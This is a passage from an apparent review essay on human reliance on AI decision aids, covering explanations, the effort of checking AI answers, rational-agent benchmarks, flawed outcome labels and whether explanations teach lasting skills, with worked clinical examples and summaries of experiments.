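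To support the claim, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations made the answer checkable in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together beat either alone. Another three showed it too, but they also did so without explanations. The remaining 21 had neither checkable explanations nor complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known.

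The earlier effort example shows why it matters how much work checking takes. Suppose an explanation lets the person catch half of the AI's errors without rejecting any right answers. When she catches an error, she works the case out herself, with the usual 85% chance of success and effort of 0.2.

| Strategy | Chance of a right answer | Payoff if the penalty is 1 | Payoff if the penalty is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
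| Accept the AI's answer | 80% | 0.60 | −1.20 |
| Work it out alone | 85% | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| Check, at a cost of 0.20 | 88.5% | 0.55 | −0.49 |
| Check, at a cost of 0.05 | 88.5% | 0.70 | −0.34 |

If checking the AI's answer takes as much effort as doing the task, a clinician with little at stake will accept the answer unchecked, even though the patient would want her to check. If checking takes little effort, it becomes the best choice for both clinician and patient, and the clinician and the AI together outperform either one working alone.

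### The maze experiments

One of the five successful tasks came from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Most earlier experiments had found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Vasconcelos and her colleagues suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. They ran five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and measured how often people accepted wrong answers from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Outcome labels are reasonable here because the screen shows everything needed to find the right exit.

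In the first study, highlighting the AI's path made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 squares wide). It made no detectable difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

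In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when a correct maze paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. This is better evidence about effort than the comparison of maze sizes, because a larger reward can make people better at mazes only by making them try harder. A large maze is both more tiring, which raises $\lambda$ in the formula, and harder to get right, which lowers $P_H$. Both changes make accepting the AI's answer more attractive.

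The experiments also gave people unusually trustworthy explanations. The AI's path was always valid when its answer was right and always crossed a wall when its answer was wrong, so finding one crossed wall proved the answer wrong. Real explanations are less reliable. Fok and Weld point out that an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, and that a bad reason does not prove the answer wrong. Even in their own maze, an invalid path does not rule out another path that works.

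Later work found a similar pattern in less artificial tasks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking facts, in cases where the AI was not very confident. When people saw the evidence the AI had collected, without its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the verdict would have been right and did not change noticeably where it would have been wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that seeing the AI's top two suggestions helped people when checking them took less effort than doubting their own first answer, for instance when the suggestions pointed to the relevant part of a long text. This is a qualitative reading of results the researchers had already seen, so it supports the effort account less strongly than would an experiment that changed how much effort checking took.

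Blanchard and colleagues draw a related distinction between features that make an answer easier to check and features that make it look more authoritative. The Theta experiment fits this distinction, since links to sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations alone did not. An explanation can take up as much of the screen as a list of sources without making the answer easier to check.

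### Explanations that help without proving anything

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that Fok and Weld ask too much of an explanation. They say that a verifiable explanation, in decision-theoretic terms, is one that directly reveals the true state. But a heat map that gives only a hint of a mistake can also be useful, as the case of the misoptimizing agent showed.

Suppose an AI reads 80 of 100 scans correctly. On 20 of the 100, its heat map highlights something odd, such as the edge of the image, and the AI gets only eight of those right. It gets 72 of the other 80 right. A doctor who is right 85% of the time on both kinds of scan can read the 20 with odd heat maps herself and accept the AI's answer on the rest. She will get 17 + 72 = 89 right, more than she or the AI would get alone, while reading only a fifth of the scans.

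Guo, Ustun and Hullman add that showing the doctor the same summary of the AI's accuracy for every case may still help by persuading her to use what she knows about the patient.

This refutes the strict claim that only verifiable explanations can help. Fok and Weld also have a looser version, in which verification is a matter of degree and an explanation helps by reducing the effort it takes. They accept that some explanations expose an AI's errors without proving the right answer, but they think this is rare because wrong answers often come with credible reasons. Researchers could test how often heat maps give such warnings before recruiting participants, by calculating how much an explanation improves predictions of whether the AI is right.

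### Whether effort can excuse any choice

If effort counts, a defender can excuse almost any careless decision by saying that the effort must have been large. In the formula, a person who accepts answers from a less accurate AI is rational as long as

$$\lambda \ge (P_H - P_{AI})(\gamma + \beta)$$

and some value of $\lambda$ always satisfies this. An explanation that fits every choice predicts nothing, so the effort cost has to come from somewhere other than the choice it is supposed to justify.

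Researchers can measure effort by how much money people would give up to avoid it. In the last of the maze studies, 76 participants chose between solving a maze alone for a set amount and accepting less money to have the AI's help. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that they valued the help more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was simpler. If someone is indifferent between a dollar for working alone and 80 cents with help, the help is worth 20 cents to her. Part of that value may come from a better chance of getting the answer right, so a researcher would need to subtract that part before treating the rest as effort. A stricter test would use the amount a person gives up in one set of mazes to predict when she accepts the AI's answers without checking them in another set.

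Researchers can also vary the stakes. An effort cost of 0.2 justifies giving up 10 points of accuracy when the reward and penalty add up to 2, but only 5 points when they add up to 4. When the sum is 11, a doctor who still accepts answers from an AI 5 points less accurate than she is would need an effort cost of at least 0.55 to justify that choice. If an independent measure puts her effort cost near 0.2, saving effort does not justify it.

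Time is the easiest part of the effort to record, and a hospital can value it by what the doctor would otherwise have done. Mental strain is harder to measure. Using a questionnaire, Holstein and colleagues found that the targeted bonus raised reported strain by about 0.4 points, from 4.2 under the standard scheme. They concede that effort is subjective and varies between people and tasks, so a bonus based on an average will be too small for some and too large for others.

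Without such measurements, researchers may mistake other influences for effort. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated people who could solve a task themselves, accept an AI's answer or check it. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive, a measure of unchecked AI errors rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, although checking took the same effort. An observer who inferred effort from these choices would wrongly conclude that checking had become more tiring.

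Even an accurate measure of the decision-maker's current effort leaves out any skill she loses by deferring to the AI over the years. It also cannot determine how much risk a patient should bear to save her that effort. Holstein and colleagues accept that workers may reasonably trade a little accuracy for less mental effort when the stakes are low, but they think accuracy and fairness should come first in medicine and criminal justice, whatever the worker prefers.

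## Whose priors, information and payoffs the standard assumes

Besides effort, an analyst has to specify how common the disease is, what the doctor knew and how bad each mistake would be before calculating what an ideal agent would do. Critics suspect that the choice of these values determines the verdict.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the flagged-patient example, 10% of patients have the disease, and the AI is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy. A biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 20%. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, so the ideal doctor orders the biopsy.

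Suppose the hospital now uses the same AI to screen people without symptoms, of whom only 2% have the disease. The probability after a flag becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.018}{0.116} \approx 16\%$$

This is below the threshold, so the ideal doctor biopsies nobody. The AI's error rates are unchanged, but it is now worthless to her because none of its outputs can change her decision.

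Suppose the prior is 10% again, and the doctor finds a scan from five years ago that shows the same spot. Among flagged patients, 60 of the 90 healthy ones have such a scan, but only 18 of the 90 sick ones do. The finding is therefore 0.3 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. Multiplying the odds of disease by this likelihood ratio lowers them from 1 to 0.3, a probability of about 23%.

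The payoffs can change too. A threshold of 30% means a missed case is a little over twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, while a threshold of 60% means an unnecessary biopsy is one and a half times as bad as a missed case.

| Flagged patient | Chance of disease | Threshold 20% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% | Biopsy | Biopsy | No biopsy |
| Prior of 2% | 16% | No biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy |
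| Old scan shows the same spot | 23% | Biopsy | No biopsy | No biopsy |

The verdict depends on the assumptions, as critics say, but many changes to the assumptions don't alter it. In the biopsy example, a flag from the AI multiplies the odds of disease by nine, and a clear result divides them by nine. If the threshold for a biopsy is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of one to four, the ideal doctor should follow the AI whenever the prior is between about 2.7% and 69%. Two experts who put the prior at 5% and 40% should therefore make the same decision after seeing the same AI result. Researchers who are unsure of a prior can report the range over which their conclusion holds.

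### What participants were told

Experimenters have an advantage over hospitals here because they choose the cases and payments and can tell participants about both, but the audit by Hullman and colleagues shows that they rarely do. All 39 studies the standard applied to, published between 2018 and 2021, found some fault with people's decisions, such as relying too much on the AI. The auditors checked whether a rational agent who knew only what participants knew could have worked out the best answer.

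| Did participants have enough information to find the best answer? | Studies |
|---|---|
| In every condition | 7 |
| In some conditions | 3 |
| In no condition | 25 |
| The paper gave too little detail to tell | 4 |

In 25 studies, the researchers also scored participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. Fourteen studies paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers, so a participant who cared only about money had no reason to prefer one answer to another. According to the published coding, four of the 39 studies gave people enough information in every condition and scored them by the rule that determined their pay.

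Hullman and her co-authors use an invented study of flight booking to show why this matters. Participants see a flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and "the model's confidence in its prediction", which is always between 50% and 100%. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that will be delayed or turn down one that won't be. Nobody tells them how common delays are. Participants who also see an explanation follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

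Whether a participant could have found the best answer depends on what the confidence figure means. If the figure is the chance that this particular prediction is right, she should follow the AI every time, since that chance is never below half and both kinds of mistake count equally. The AI is 80% accurate, so she would accept about four wrong predictions in 20 flights, and the researchers would record the highest possible overreliance.

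But the figure might instead be how often the AI is right about flights of this kind, whether or not it predicts a delay. She would then need to know how common delays are. If one flight in ten is delayed, and the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, only 31% of the delays it predicts will happen. She should still book the flights it predicts will be delayed, but she couldn't work this out from the instructions.

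Hullman and her co-authors argue that a study relying on people's existing knowledge of which flights tend to be late would also test whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. Asking participants for their own predictions first, as in the 2024 framework, avoids this. The argument is more convincing for online volunteers than for professionals. A hospital can reasonably expect a radiologist to know roughly how common a disease is among her patients, as long as the test cases come from patients like hers.

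The audit shows that most of these studies could not support their criticisms, but it doesn't show that participants would have done better with more information. Two researchers divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so most of the classifications are one person's judgment.

### A ceiling or a verdict

The defenders' own benchmark also assumes knowledge that participants lacked. Guo, Ustun and Hullman give their ideal agent "oracle access" to the joint probabilities of signals and states. In the 2024 reliance framework, Guo and colleagues estimate those probabilities from the full experimental dataset, including the correct answers and every participant's responses. No participant had seen the full dataset.

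This causes no trouble if the benchmark is only a ceiling, because a participant with less knowledge still cannot expect to beat the ideal agent. But the 2024 framework also uses this agent to define overreliance and underreliance, which sound like criticisms of the participants. Hullman and Hartline helped write both that framework and the audit, where they say that researchers should not fault people who lacked the information to do better.

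The audit also covered two of the three experiments in the 2024 reanalysis. The auditors judged that Bansal's team had given participants enough information in every condition, but that Lai and Tan had done so only in some. The reanalysis nevertheless compares participants in all five of Lai and Tan's AI conditions with an agent who knows the full data.

A ceiling can be an unfair standard for judging participants. Suppose participants learn the flagged-patient task from 100 practice patients, 30 of whom are sick because the researchers wanted to include plenty of examples of the disease. In the real test, 10% are sick. A participant loses 3 points for an unnecessary biopsy and 2 for a missed case, so she should order a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 60%. Based on the practice patients, she should put a flagged patient's chance of disease at about 79% and order the biopsy.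 An agent with the full data would put it at 50% and not order one. The participant loses an average of 1.5 points on each flagged patient and the agent loses 1, although she made the best possible use of what she had learned.

A fair assessment would use two benchmarks, one for an agent who knows the full data and another for an agent who knows only what participants could have learned. The gap between them is how much the missing information lowers the achievable score, and the researchers or the hospital could reduce it by telling people more. Only the gap between the lower benchmark and people's actual score reflects how well they used the information they had.

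Hullman and her co-authors already define the ideal agent broadly enough to include one who has to estimate the probabilities from material in the study, such as a set of labelled examples. They also note that separate benchmarks would help when participants in different conditions receive different information. Without the lower benchmark based on an agent who has to estimate, "overreliance" in the 2024 framework means only that people followed the AI more often than someone with the full data would have.

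### Inferring what only the doctor knows

A benchmark can also be too low. If the doctor has seen the old scans and they are missing from the researcher's data, she may outperform an agent who knows everything in that data. The benchmark is then no longer an upper limit on her performance, and some of her best decisions will look like mistakes.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose to infer such private information from people's decisions. Let $X_{AI}$ be the information the AI had and $A^H$ the decisions people made. The researcher checks whether an ideal agent does better when she sees both:

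$$R_{X_{AI} \cup A^H} > R_{X_{AI}}$$

If she does, people's decisions must contain something that the AI's information lacks, and the higher score becomes the benchmark.

Suppose the threshold is 30%, with a loss of 3 for an unnecessary biopsy and 7 for a missed case. The doctor skips the biopsy for the 78 flagged patients whose old scans show the same spot. An agent who sees only the AI's output biopsies all 180 flagged patients, 90 of them unnecessarily, and loses 270 points. An agent who also sees the doctor's decisions skips the same 78 patients, because only 18 of them (23%) are sick. This agent misses those 18 cases and orders 30 unnecessary biopsies, for a loss of 216. The 54-point improvement is the value of the doctor's private information, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing that the old scans exist.

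The method can detect information only if it affects decisions. With a threshold of 20%, the doctor would biopsy these patients anyway, because their chance of disease is 23%. Her decisions would reveal nothing about the old scans. Asking her for probabilities would help, since she would give 23% for patients with such a scan and about 71% for the other flagged patients.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that some information has no value until it is combined with other information. Suppose a disease is present exactly when two blood tests disagree, and each test is positive half the time, whether or not the patient is sick. The doctor knows the result of one test and the AI has the other. Neither result alone changes the chance of disease, so neither the doctor's decisions nor the AI's predictions contain anything useful. If the doctor and the AI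 shared their results, they could tell with certainty whether the patient had the disease. A researcher who tried to infer the doctor's knowledge from her decisions would wrongly conclude that she had nothing to contribute.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The calculation with the old scans also assumed that the researcher knows how many of the 78 patients without a biopsy were sick. A hospital might not find out for years, if ever. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem when they studied New York City judges, who decide whether defendants go home or to jail before trial. The data show whether released defendants committed another crime, but not whether jailed defendants would have. A judge who jails someone whom an algorithm rates as safe may have made a mistake, or may have noticed something in court that was not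 in the algorithm's data.

The researchers used the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so different judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. An algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 whom it would jail. Because the later conduct of all 90 is on record, the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 commit crimes, the strict judge jailed the wrong people, whatever private information she had.

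In one of the paper's simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The researchers also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide, and it made better decisions than the judges themselves. If judges had been using valuable private information, their departures from their usual pattern should have improved their decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) write in the working-paper version that judges instead seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. This is a reason for caution when inferring what people know from their decisions, because unexplained variation in those decisions may come from mood rather than knowledge.

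### Payoffs that the analyst left out

A judge might also have goals that the algorithm ignores. She may care more about violent crimes than others, or want to avoid widening racial disparities in jailing. Her decisions could then look bad to an analyst who counts every crime equally, even if they serve her goals well. Kleinberg and colleagues checked these two goals and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This makes it hard to defend the judges on those grounds, but they could still have had other goals that nobody checked.

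Economists have also looked for decisions that would be mistakes under any reasonable payoffs. Researchers know neither what decision-makers want nor what information they have, so Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, assumes something weaker than a full set of payoffs, namely that certain characteristics of a case affect the risk but not how bad each mistake would be.

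The logic of the test can be illustrated with biopsies. Suppose a doctor's payoffs may depend on a patient's age but not on which of two machines made the scan. Among patients of the same age, 40% of those she leaves alone after a scan on the old machine are sick, while only 10% of those she biopsies after a scan on the new machine are. If she had accurate beliefs and used a single threshold, then:

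- everyone she left alone was at or below the threshold, so it must be at least 40%;
- everyone she biopsied was at or above the threshold, so it must be at most 10%.

No threshold meets both conditions. Private information cannot explain the pattern either, because accurate probabilities must average to the actual rate of disease in each group. The doctor must be misjudging the risk, and the researcher can conclude this without knowing how the doctor weighs a missed case against an unnecessary biopsy.

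This conclusion holds only if the assumption about the machines is right. If the new machine serves a remote area where patients cannot easily return for a second scan, missing a case may be worse, and a lower threshold would make sense. Researchers also need a way to estimate how many of the untreated patients were sick. The published version by Rambachan (2024) applies the test to bail decisions in New York City and estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The method can miss mistakes that are consistent with some threshold, so the true share could be higher.

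### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that the recorded outcome is often not the one that matters. AI systems learn to predict outcomes that appear in records, such as re-arrest or loan default, but the people who use them care about something broader, such as danger to the public or creditworthiness. Re-arrest is an imperfect measure of danger because police may arrest someone who did nothing, and many crimes never lead to an arrest.

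Judges sometimes release young defendants whom an AI rates as high-risk, because they consider young people less culpable. If a researcher grades the judges' decisions by re-arrest, these releases will look like underreliance. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers in Pennsylvania decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said they override it partly because they are trying to judge whether the child is in danger now.

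An invented example shows how badly such a label can distort the results. Suppose an AI predicts placement in foster care perfectly, and a social worker reviews the same 100 reports:

| Child's situation | Reports | Flagged by the AI | Flagged by the social worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger, later placed | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| In danger, never placed | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Not in danger, later placed | 8 | 8 | 0 |
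| Not in danger, never placed | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Judged by placement, the AI is right about all 100 children and the social worker about 84. Judged by actual danger, she is right about 96 and the AI about 84, and she is right about 14 of the 16 children they disagree on. But a study that used placement as the correct answer would count all 16 as underreliance, and might recommend training her to defer to the AI.

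The rational-agent standard has the same problem. If the analyst uses placement as the state of the world, the ideal agent will agree with the AI every time and get a perfect score while misjudging 16 children. The benchmark is then the best score anyone could get at predicting placement, even though predicting placement is not the social worker's job.

Decisions can also change the outcome that researchers later use to grade them. If a social worker correctly sees that a child is in danger and gets the family help, the child may never need foster care. The AI's low score will then look right and her intervention will look unnecessary. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies often avoid this problem by asking people to predict things like house prices or the nutrients in food, which no earlier decision in the study has affected. A measure of reliance that works well on those tasks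 may therefore not work in child welfare.

A correction has to account for both flawed outcome labels and decisions that affect outcomes. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing corrections for flawed labels didn't account for the effects of decisions, and developed a method that does. Any such method still needs an assumption about how the recorded outcome relates to the one people care about.

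Human judgments can be poor labels too. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns to reproduce a radiologist's diagnoses. Its designers hope it will capture her considered judgment, but the data contain what she wrote at the time, perhaps in a hurry. Scored against these labels, a doctor who disagreed with the AI after thinking carefully could score lower than one who repeated the radiologist's mistake.

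### Testing every payoff at once

Where the outcome is right but people disagree about the payoffs, the defenders have a more ambitious reply than trying a few plausible values. Sometimes one source of information is at least as good as another whatever the payoffs are. Guo, Ustun and Hullman test for this with an ordering due to Blackwell, whose theorem they also used in their proof about explanations. Signal $V_1$ is more informative than signal $V_2$ in Blackwell's sense if

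$$R^{u}_{V_1} \ge R^{u}_{V_2} \quad \text{for every payoff function } u$$

where $R^{u}_{V}$ is the ideal agent's expected payoff when she sees $V$ and the payoffs are $u$.

For example, compare the AI that is right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy with an older one that is right about 80% of each. A doctor with the new AI could imitate the old one by reversing one result in eight at random:

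$$0.9 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = 0.8$$

Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that the new AI is at least as useful to an ideal doctor, however common the disease is and however she weighs the two mistakes. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as good for every possible payoff, someone who has it can imitate the other by adding noise.

When the state is yes-or-no, any payoff function can be broken down into simple rules that each have a single threshold, like the biopsy rule. So instead of checking every payoff function one by one, which is impossible, a researcher can compare the two signals at every threshold between 0 and 100%. If one signal is never worse, she can recommend it without settling the argument about payoffs. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of check in their 2025 work on complementary information.

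Guo, Ustun and Hullman also propose reporting the worst case, meaning the smallest gain that a signal $X$ offers at any threshold $\mu$:

$$\min_{\mu}\left(R^{u_\mu}_{X} - R^{u_\mu}_{\varnothing}\right)$$

The smallest gain over all possible thresholds is uninformative because it is always zero: a doctor with a threshold of 0 would biopsy everyone whatever she learned. In the original example, the AI's flag helps only when the threshold is between about 1.2% and 50%. To get a useful worst case, the researcher has to limit the range to thresholds that somebody would defend, such as 5% to 30%. Choosing that range again requires a judgment about payoffs, but people are much more likely to agree on a range than on an exact figure.

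A researcher who wants to assess people, and not just signals, faces another limit. She can recalculate the ideal agent's decisions for any payoffs, but not the participants' decisions. A doctor who ordered a biopsy at a threshold of 20% might not have ordered one at 60%, so grading that decision by the second threshold would be unfair. This is the same mistake as paying people by one rule and scoring them by another. If participants report probabilities under a proper scoring rule, the researcher can work out which decisions their beliefs imply at any threshold, but not whether they would have made those decisions.

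### Two signals with no overall winner

In many comparisons of two signals, neither is better for every payoff. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are sick and a doctor must decide whom to treat. Test A identifies half of the sick patients with certainty and gives no result for anyone else. Test B does the same for half of the healthy patients.

With test A, the doctor can identify 250 of the sick patients. The other 750 patients include 250 who are sick, so each has a 33% chance of being sick. With test B, she can identify 250 of the healthy patients, and each of the other 750 has a 67% chance of being sick.

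If the treatment is dangerous, the doctor might want to be at least 80% sure that a patient is sick before using it. Without a test she would treat nobody, since each patient has a 50% chance of being sick. Test A gives her 250 patients she can safely treat. Test B is useless to her, because even the patients it doesn't clear have only a 67% chance of being sick.

If the treatment is mild and the disease is serious, her threshold might be 20%, and without a test she would treat everyone. Test A now changes nothing, because the patients without a result still have a 33% chance of being sick. Test B spares 250 healthy patients the treatment.

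The table shows how much each test saves her at different thresholds, with the less serious mistake counting as one point:

| Treatment threshold | Points saved by test A | Points saved by test B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 250 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 250 | 0 |

Test A is better at every threshold above 50% and test B at every threshold below it. An experiment that measured only accuracy would in effect set the threshold at 50%. An ideal doctor would then get 75% of patients right with either test, so the researchers would report that the two were equally useful. Which of two explanations is better can also depend on the threshold, if one display helps doctors confirm a disease and the other helps them rule it out.

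## Explanations that help people learn

Which of two explanations is better can also depend on how long the researcher measures their effects. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, notes that most evaluations of AI fact-checking tools measure only what happens while people use them. But a doctor may learn something from an explanation and use it a month later, when the system is down or she has moved to a hospital without it. An explanation could therefore be worth showing even if it leaves accuracy unchanged, or lowers it, while people are using the system.

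### Two right answers now or five later

Suppose two groups of equally skilled doctors use the same AI for 100 cases each, and only one group sees explanations. The explanations are a little distracting, so doctors who see them get 78 cases right instead of 80. Both groups then work through another 100 cases without the AI.

| | With the AI | Later, without the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 80 | 60 | 140 |
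| AI's answer and explanation | 78 | 65 | 143 |
| Difference | −2 | +5 | +3 |

The explanation does harm over the first 100 cases but helps over a longer run, so researchers can correctly report either result, depending on when they stop.

The explanation leads to one more right answer in every 20 unaided cases, so it makes up for the two right answers lost initially after 40 such cases. If the AI is unavailable for only one case in ten, the doctors will need 400 further cases to get there, and by then they may have forgotten what they learned.

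### How to test for learning

To detect such a gain, researchers have to measure people's skill before they get the AI's help, while they have it and after it is gone. The final test needs new cases, because otherwise people might just remember the old answers.

A test of learning also needs a comparison group, since people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles much better in the last phase than in the first, both without AI. Those who had asked for AI help in between solved 3.42 items per minute at the end, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so the slower group may have been weaker from the start.

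Trattner recommends comparing AI users both with people who practise the same task without AI and with people who do something unrelated. People might learn more from an explanation than from no practice, but less than from the practice it replaces. He also recommends delaying the final test to separate lasting learning from a short-lived effect.

A drop in performance when the AI is taken away is not evidence of lost skill. In the example, doctors who saw only the AI's answers fell from 80 right to 60, but they might also have scored 60 before they started using the AI.

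### An explanation without the answer

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports an early set of experiments of this kind. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, was needed for three different questions. Participants answered one without help, one with help from a simulated AI that was always right, and one afterwards.

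The researchers measured each gain as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50% right to 75% counts as 0.5. They tested three kinds of help in separate experiments, each of which also included questions where participants learned only whether they had been right:

| Help from the AI | Participants | Gain while helped | Later gain | Later gain with only right-or-wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
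| Answer and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but only the explanation without an answer led to detectable learning. A repeat of the experiment with 270 new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw the AI's answer didn't need to think about the explanation, while people who saw only the explanation had to use it to work out an answer.

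Asking people to answer first did not help them learn, although in the reanalysis of Fogliato's experiment it seemed to bring people's reliance closer to the right amount. People may therefore learn nothing from a display that improves their reliance.

No single experiment compared all three kinds of help. The displays also differed in their green arrows, which pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the AI's answer otherwise. The final questions came very soon after the help, since the whole first experiment took a median of six minutes. These explanations stated general facts about food that apply to other meals, whereas a heat map of one patient's scan may contain nothing that applies to the next patient.

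### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Withholding the answer may be impractical in a busy clinic. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept the AI's answer and changed the explanation. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. With an ordinary explanation, participants read why pilates suited her. With a contrastive explanation, they read that many people would choose resistance training, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the likely mistake with a model trained on other people's unaided choices.

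The 628 participants did five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned kind of help and five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14. The final scores below are adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks:

| | Right during the 14 tasks | Right afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 47% |
| Contrastive explanation, after the person's own answer | 57% | 43% |
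| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| No AI | about 30% | 32% |

The study found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation during the 14 tasks. Afterwards, though, people who had seen contrastive explanations scored eight percentage points higher than those who had seen ordinary ones, a gain of less than half a question out of five. Contrastive explanations did not make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes, since both groups accepted 58% of its wrong suggestions.

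It is less clear that predicting the person's mistake caused the improvement. People who saw a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41% afterwards, and the difference between that and 47% could be due to chance. The comparison with the group that had no AI may also favor the AI groups, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but do not report doing so for the group without AI. This is less of a problem when comparing the two explanation groups, since the same rule applied to both.

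How much participants learned was not correlated with how competent they felt, so a satisfaction survey could not replace the final test.

### A rule or an exact instruction

An AI can also tell people the rule behind an action instead of the action itself. *Algorithmic Advice* (Sinchaisri, 2026) reports two experiments with a game about driving an electric car through uncertain traffic. Every charging stop takes 30 minutes plus the charging time, and running out of power adds 300 minutes. Some players received precise tips that gave the exact percentage to charge. Others received broad tips, such as to charge just enough for the current stretch and the next.

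In an experiment with 102 people, players did better with precise tips than with broad ones while the tips lasted. After the tips stopped, 76% of players who had received broad tips kept to the best strategy, compared with 55% of those who had received precise ones. The broad-tip group also had better scores afterwards, but that difference was not conclusive.

Another experiment, with 400 people, tested how far the learning carried over. Broad tips had an advantage on a map with the same stretches of road but different traffic, where players had to change their charging plan. These tips had no advantage on a longer map that players had never seen.

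Some players also received a reason with each tip, for example that a larger charge now saves a 30-minute stop later. Among these players, Sinchaisri found no difference in later performance between those given precise tips and those given broad ones. This suggests that an explanation can make up for some of what people fail to learn from exact instructions, though the study may have missed a real difference.

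Sinchaisri concludes that people learn by turning a rule into an action themselves. The result with added reasons does not fit this conclusion well, because players who were told exactly how much to charge had nothing left to work out. Buçinca's participants also learned from explanations that came with an answer. Making people work out the answer may be one way to get them to think about an explanation, but it does not seem necessary.

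General advice does not always have this pattern of benefits and drawbacks. In *The Forest for the Trees* (2025), Szőcs, Zhou and Wu gave 97 people either high-level or low-level suggestions in a puzzle about choosing colours. High-level suggestions worked better while people had them. When the suggestions stopped, scores fell in both groups by amounts that did not differ significantly. However, each round had its own scoring rule, so people could carry little from one round to the next.

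### When explanations taught people nothing

The largest of these experiments found no learning. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, asked 1,200 people to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Everyone labelled ten photographs alone, then ten with an AI, then ten more alone. Two groups saw only the AI's prediction, with or without its confidence. Four other groups also saw an explanation, either visual features that mattered to the prediction or similar photographs from the training data.

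The AI made people more accurate while they had its help, but adding explanations to its predictions didn't improve accuracy further, and no group did better on the last ten photographs than on the first ten. Showing similar photographs as explanations also made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. They agreed with 63% or 69% of its wrong predictions, depending on the method, compared with 47% for people who saw only the prediction.

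Chiaburu and colleagues note that participants may have been tired by the end, which could have hidden some learning. Every group also had the AI in the middle phase, so the experiment cannot show how much participants would have learned from practising on 20 photographs without it.

*Let people fail!* (2024) did include a group that practised alone. Participants learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant, and the other four groups received advice and explanations from a computer or a humanoid robot. The self-taught group beat three of the four advised groups on the final test, including the group that received contrastive explanations from the computer. The researchers had expected the advised groups to learn more.

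The self-taught participants decided faster, so they got more practice in the same time, but they also caused more accidents. These did no harm in a simulator, but a hospital could not let its doctors learn this way on patients. The result shows why the comparison group matters. In the exercise study, people without AI got about 30% right during the 14 tasks and 32% afterwards, so practice alone taught them almost nothing and an explanation could easily do better. In the power plant study, people could see the effects of their own actions, so it was much harder for explanations to improve on practice alone.

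### Skills after using AI at work

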